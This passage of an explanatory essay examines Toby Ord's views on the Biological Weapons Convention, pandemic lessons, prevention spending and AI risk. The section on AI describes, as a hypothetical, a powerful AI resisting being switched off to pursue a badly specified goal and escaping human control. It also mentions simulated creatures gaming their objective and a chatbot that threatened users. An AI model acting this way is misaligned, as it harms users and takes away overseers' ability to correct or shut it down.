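Inspections might be worth having even if they missed some laboratories. Hart quotes Fred Iklé, who later directed the US arms control agency and argued in 1961 that evidence of a violation must strike the public "as authoritative and impartial". Without an international inspectorate, much of the evidence comes from the intelligence services of rival states, and such evidence rarely meets that standard.

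### Does a small budget show neglect?

If member states multiplied the budget by ten, they could pay for more staff, longer meetings and better help for poorer countries, but they would still have no right to enter a suspicious laboratory. Only a new agreement could create that right, and the lack of one is a larger problem than the small budget that the McDonald's comparison highlights.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that when choosing between causes, he starts by asking how important, tractable and neglected a problem is, and that the value of working on it depends on all three together. A tiny budget is evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show that extra money would achieve much. After more than two decades without agreement on verification, there is reason to doubt that it would.

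The treaty's budget is also a poor measure of what governments spend on biological threats. The Federation of American Scientists' post *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* reports that the United States alone spent or allocated over $36 billion on biodefence in the years after 2001. Only 2 per cent of that was for preventing other countries and terrorists from acquiring or using biological weapons. That share is still about $720 million, hundreds of times the treaty's yearly budget, but devoting the other 98 per cent to coping with an attack is close to what Ord is complaining about.

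Axios reported a broader version of the complaint, Ord's estimate that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks. Whether that is true depends on which spending counts as prevention. Most biodefence money is for attacks and outbreaks far smaller than the ones that concern Ord, so he can reasonably leave it out, but some of what it buys, such as better vaccines and faster detection, would help in the worst cases too. Ice cream is also an odd benchmark because, unlike protection from human extinction, it is something people can buy just for themselves. The comparison is a fair reason to suspect that the world spends too little, but it doesn't show how much would be enough.

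Ord claims more broadly that humanity "doesn't have its priorities in order", and the treaty's unpaid bills may be the best evidence. In 2017, late payments threatened to close the support unit and cancel meetings, and the ambassadors of Russia, Britain and the United States wrote to other members urging them to pay, according to Arms Control Law. The Trench reported that the UN would no longer arrange meetings or renew staff contracts without cash in advance.

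According to BWPP, members paid on average 90 per cent of what they owed each year, and by December 2018 the arrears were only about $236,000. That averages about $1,300 for each of some 180 members. The debt still disrupted the annual meeting, where delegates spent one day in a smaller room without interpreters to save money. Inattention, rather than disagreement about verification, probably explains the failure to pay such small sums.

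*BWC Meeting Stumbles Over Money, Politics* (Mackby, 2019) reports that the same meeting agreed to create the reserve fund so that the treaty could keep paying for meetings and staff. By November 2019 the fund contained about $275,000, according to BWPP, and the treaty's finances had become more stable. The worst of the cash crisis had therefore passed by the time Ord's book came out.

### The treaty since 2020

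Politics has remained the bigger problem. Members had avoided discussing verification for about twenty years before they took it up again in 2023, in a working group on strengthening the treaty. But a Russian objection to the rules of procedure took up most of that December's three-day annual meeting, and the delegates decided almost nothing.

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to strengthen the treaty, and he proposed a verification system that uses AI. The United States had opposed verification for more than two decades (The Trench, 2025). But Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject, and the White House published no plan. AI might help analysts spot suspicious patterns in trade or research, but inspectors would still need the right to visit laboratories.

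In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (December 2025), Fluegel urged the treaty's members to stop analysing the proposal's details and use the political opportunity. Their next chance to take major decisions is the Tenth Review Conference, due by 2027. UNODA lists preparations for the conference among the activities that voluntary contributions support. The EU's latest funding decision runs until 2028.

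## What did Ord think the pandemic taught about AI and other catastrophes?

Ord thinks people usually wait for a catastrophe before they act. The Biological Weapons Convention has had no inspectors for half a century, and no catastrophe has yet forced its members to agree on any. Ord told Fitch, who interviewed him about *The Precipice* for the Los Angeles Review of Books' blog, that after a disaster people can work out what failed, and that seeing how bad things are gives them the will to change them. He had described a weakness in this process to Axios, which is that people forget past disasters. COVID-19 fitted that description, because by 2020 hardly anyone remembered the 1918 influenza.

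Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe in this way, so governments would have to act beforehand, as Ord told Fitch, "without salient examples from our parents' generation ringing in our ears". COVID-19 is good evidence that fading memory matters, and budgets that later governments cannot easily cut are one partial remedy. It is much weaker evidence about existential catastrophes, because people survived it and could learn from it.

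In his answers to Gronlund in April 2020, Ord suggested two substitutes for experience, which were to pay the comparatively small costs that experts recommend for preventing predictable catastrophes and to study similar events and near misses. He had described a near miss from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to the Future of Life Institute. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain ordered his crew to fire it and the political officer agreed, which would have been enough on any other submarine in the flotilla. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

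Ord thought that firing the torpedo would probably have led to full-scale nuclear war, though he guessed that humanity would have survived it. He acknowledged that much about the incident is unknown, including whether the captain would have backed down anyway. People can often disagree about whether a near miss shows that the world was lucky or that a safeguard worked.

Acting without experience also means relying on less certain probabilities. Ord explained to Fitch that estimating a 1 per cent chance accurately might take a thousand trials, and nobody can run even one trial of human extinction. He admitted that relying on looser estimates risks overreaction, and that institutions determined never to fail might overreach and damage humanity's future in a different way.

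### Why successful prevention looks excessive

Ord told Gronlund that successful preventive measures always look excessive because little damage follows them. They can only be judged fairly against the damage they prevented, which nobody sees.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a pandemic that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion a year. A programme that cut the chance by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent, would be worth $10 billion a year, so it would be a bargain at $5 billion a year. But voters would struggle to notice any benefit. The chance of getting through a decade without such a pandemic would be about 90.4 per cent without the programme and 91.4 per cent with it. Most likely, governments would spend $50 billion over a decade in which no such pandemic would have happened even without the programme.

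But a useless programme would probably be followed by ten quiet years too. Ord's point is a good reason not to call prevention wasteful just because no disaster came, but it cannot show that a particular measure works. Officials need other evidence for that, such as results from realistic exercises or how quickly laboratories catch small outbreaks.

The science writer Chivers (2021) applied the same reasoning to a set of British proposals that Ord had helped to write. They would cost less than £50 million a year, and the pandemic had by then cost Britain about £300 billion, or 6,000 times as much. To break even, the proposals would have to lower the yearly chance of another loss that size by 1 in 6,000, which is one sixtieth of the chance if it is 1 per cent a year. That is a small reduction, though nobody has shown that the proposals would achieve it.

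### What he wanted governments to do

Ord's main practical suggestion to Gronlund was to invest "a vast amount" in disease surveillance, especially in new genetic sequencing methods that might detect an unfamiliar pathogen much earlier. He stressed that this would also help against engineered pandemics.

Ord described the technique in more detail in *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to the British Parliament in January 2021. When doctors could not diagnose a patient, they would send a sample to a central laboratory. The laboratory would sequence the genetic material of every organism in the sample and look for the closest matches in a database of known pathogens, at a cost of about £100 a sample. Ord wrote that the closest match for COVID-19 would have been SARS, with enough differences to show that the virus was new. He wanted Britain to use the technique nationwide within five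 years.

Early detection helps only if somebody acts on it. Ord told Gronlund that countries watching an outbreak elsewhere have to realise that "it can happen here just as easily". Britain's governments were slow to realise this in 2020.

Much of his evidence to Parliament was therefore about who should be responsible for extreme risks. He proposed small units in government departments to manage particular extreme risks, a deputy national security adviser to hold departments to account, and an independent institute to audit the whole system. The package would cost £8.26 million a year. He also wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen every order for dangerous pathogens.

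### Where AI comes in

The largest single risk Ord estimates is from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values and which people cannot reliably control. He gives it a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He told Wiblin and colleagues that this can be seen as the product of two guesses: a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity, and a 20 per cent chance that, if they do, they lose control of the future.

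The second guess is based on the idea that humans control their own future, and that of chimpanzees, because humans are intelligent and able to cooperate, and that a more intelligent system could take over that control. Chivers illustrates how such a system's goals might go wrong with an experiment in which programmers evolved simulated creatures to travel quickly from one point to another. The programmers hoped for clever limbs, but the creatures evolved into tall towers that fell over in the right direction. This was harmless in a simulation, but a far more powerful system with a badly specified goal could do great damage. It might also resist being switched off, because it could not then achieve its goal.

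Surveys of AI researchers give both guesses some support. Ord told Fitch about a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers, who on average gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform human workers at every task by 2061. Ord's own guess extends to about 2120, though for a somewhat higher standard. Chivers reports that researchers surveyed in the same period put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI at about one in six, close to Ord's 20 per cent. Chivers is "faintly sceptical" of this figure because only about a third of those asked replied.

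These are opinions about something that has never happened, and the total depends heavily on them. If the chance of losing control were 2 per cent, the total would be 1 in 100. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, quotes Ord's caution that the numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". But his guess about losing control could easily be wrong by more than an order of magnitude.

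In 2020 Ord rarely connected COVID-19 to AI. When Gronlund asked him what the pandemic could teach about "other catastrophic risks like nuclear war, AI, etc", he gave general lessons and mentioned neither nuclear war nor AI. His October opinion piece did not mention AI either.

He made the link explicit in evidence to Parliament the following January. He listed unaligned AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change, and argued that COVID-19 had shown how poorly Britain planned for extreme risks in general. He asked for a body to track AI progress, more specialists in government, free computing power for safety researchers and a commitment to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The costed AI proposals, including a new government unit, came to about £2.45 million a year, against about £830,000 for biosecurity. Some of the biggest ideas, including the computing fund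 and nationwide sequencing, had no price, so these sums are not a reliable guide to his priorities.

Ord also connected the two subjects in a Guardian opinion piece that March, and in June in *Future Proof*, a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Ord, Mercer and colleagues (2021) compared the moment to 1945, when Britain came out of a catastrophe and founded the National Health Service. They urged the government to act while the scale of the tragedy was "alive in our minds". According to Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021), the report concentrates on AI and biosecurity.

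### How far the comparison holds

Epidemiologists who warned about a respiratory pandemic could point to the 1918 influenza, SARS and the swine flu of 2009. They understood how such viruses spread, and most countries had public health officials whose job was to respond to outbreaks. Someone worried about unaligned AI in 2020 had no past disaster to cite and no comparable profession to turn to. Toy examples like the falling towers existed, but it takes a long chain of argument to get from them to the end of civilisation.

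Ord's advice to listen to experts is much harder to follow for AI than for pandemics. Experts broadly agreed that another pandemic would come, but AI researchers disagreed about how dangerous their work was. The people who studied how to control advanced AI had often chosen the subject because they were already worried. Ord told Fitch that these specialists were among the leading voices of concern, and that this worried him. Their concern is some evidence of danger, but weaker evidence than if they had started out neutral.

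The remedies differ too. When COVID-19 arrived, governments already knew about quarantine, tests and vaccines, and could still use them after the virus had spread. Ord doesn't expect a similar chance to respond after an AI system has escaped human control. There was no AI equivalent of a vaccine to stockpile, and much of what he wanted from government was research into basic unsolved questions, such as how to train a system to pursue a goal too complex to write down.

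Another difference is that a country might fall behind its competitors by holding back a powerful technology, whereas storing protective equipment carries no such risk. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he did not recommend trying to slow technological progress, partly because other countries could get ahead and create a similar amount of risk. He preferred building institutions that help countries make decisions together.

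The comparison is more convincing as evidence about governments. If they neglected a danger with many precedents, they will probably neglect an unprecedented one too, and Ord told Gronlund that humanity learns "even worse if the catastrophe is unprecedented". That is a good reason to set up a body that looks for unfamiliar risks, but not a reason to think that the risk from AI is 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000.

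### Preparing for the last disaster

Even a government that learns from a catastrophe may learn too narrowly. Ord attached to his evidence a paper by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, both affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They warned that planners tend to "prepare to fight the last war". After swine flu, Britain worried about influenza, and then it faced a coronavirus. Ord added the example of volcanic ash. Officials put it on the national risk assessment in 2012, after two Icelandic eruptions had caused trouble, although evidence of the danger dated back to the 1700s.

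The United States did something similar after the anthrax letters of 2001. A congressional investigation found in 2021 that, for a decade, the government had spent nearly half of the national medical stockpile's budget on anthrax vaccine.

Preparing for the last disaster works when the next one resembles it. Hilton and Baylon note that countries that had suffered from SARS had better plans for COVID-19. They worried that Britain would respond to COVID-19 by preparing only for pandemics, when the next catastrophe could be a solar storm, a nuclear incident or an unexpected effect of new technology. Ord's answer, which Chivers quotes, was "We need to look beyond the next coronavirus."

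His proposals partly achieve this. An official responsible for all extreme risks costs little and can notice a neglected one. But most equipment serves a particular purpose. Sequencing laboratories and spare ventilators, for example, would not help a government withstand a solar storm or control an AI system. Governments still have to decide how much to spend on each danger, and they cannot do that without the uncertain probabilities that Ord's critics dispute.

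### What Ord thought by 2024

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord revised his view of how people behave in an emergency. In the book, he had expected a clear and present danger, such as an asteroid heading for Earth, to unite humanity. COVID-19 did bring people together at first, but as the crisis dragged on they divided along existing national and political lines. He now advised expecting a few months of unity and using them well.

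He had also lost some respect for the World Health Organization and America's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One explanation he had heard was that their skills had declined over decades without a crisis to test them. If so, institutions can forget the lessons of a crisis just as voters can, and creating a new institution is not enough to preserve those lessons.

The best surprise was that several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year. Ord said that vaccine development had previously taken at least ten years, which is an overstatement, since the mumps vaccine took about four in the 1960s. He was also enthusiastic about cleaning indoor air with better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light, because this works against unfamiliar pathogens, requires little of the public and does not help anyone make a weapon.

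His view of the virus's origin had shifted too. In October 2020 he wrote of a single infected animal, but by 2024 he considered a laboratory escape very plausible and said credible investigations were about evenly split. He was amazed that people seemed so indifferent, and that research to make pathogens more dangerous was continuing much as before. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind.

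Ord judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, because the most extreme warming now looked less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in February 2026. He saw many changes affecting the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear overall rise or fall in either. None of his estimates had changed much, partly because he rounds most of them to the nearest factor of ten.

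Ord found the shift from game-playing AI systems to language models somewhat reassuring. Language models had been trained on vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong, so the remaining problem was to make them care about it. They were also not by nature agents that pursue goals through their own actions, so the scenario in his book no longer applied directly. But he worried that competition between the largest technology companies would lead to riskier releases. Microsoft had already released a chatbot that threatened its users, though Ord thought it was simulating a vengeful character and did not really want revenge.

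Part of that reassurance no longer holds. Ord expected that people would be able to build powerful agents from language models, and developers have since done so.

### AI and engineered pandemics

In the 2024 talk, Ord also argued that language models could make it easier for malicious people to learn how to create a pandemic. He thought AI would speed up the spread of biotechnology, which already worried him, rather than create a new kind of danger.

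The evidence since then is mixed. In 2025 researchers found that leading models could give expert-level help with practical problems in virology. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting a set of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the whole workflow, so there was no sign that AI gave an overall advantage. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

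This suggests that practical skill was still a serious barrier for beginners, as it was for Aum Shinrikyo. It is less reassuring about people who already have training, and about later models, which are considerably more capable than the 2025 models used in the trial.

### Was COVID-19 the warning shot Ord hoped for?

Ord thought the pandemic had taught only a limited amount about AI and other catastrophes. In the 2024 talk, he called it a warning shot and said it had punctured humanity's "air of invincibility". People who had lived through lockdowns could now imagine a disaster that swept the world and changed daily life for years. In 2020 he had told AlterNet to expect a kind of immunity, but in the talk he said the immune response had been weaker than expected.

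Specialists had predicted a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments would spend heavily for a while and then lose interest. They mainly wanted to ensure that the money covered many kinds of pandemic and that nobody could divert it later. According to Ord, the panic never came, and new spending on biodefence was disappointingly weak in Britain and even worse in the United States. The Trump administration proposed cutting the 2026 budget of the main American agency for developing medical countermeasures by about a third, but Congress refused.

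The largest international response is the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. It commits countries to better prevention and surveillance and to fairer sharing of vaccines. But governments left the hardest part, the rules for exchanging pathogen samples and the products made from them, to an annex that they had to settle before any country could sign. The United States took no part in the final talks. The agreement deals only with pandemics and gives the organisation no power to give countries orders.

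World leaders took up AI, as Ord had wanted. In 2023 Britain hosted a summit at which 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety, and President Biden issued an executive order on the most advanced systems. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ord called the change in attitudes amazing, but he traced it to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and to public warnings from leading AI scientists. He did not credit the pandemic.
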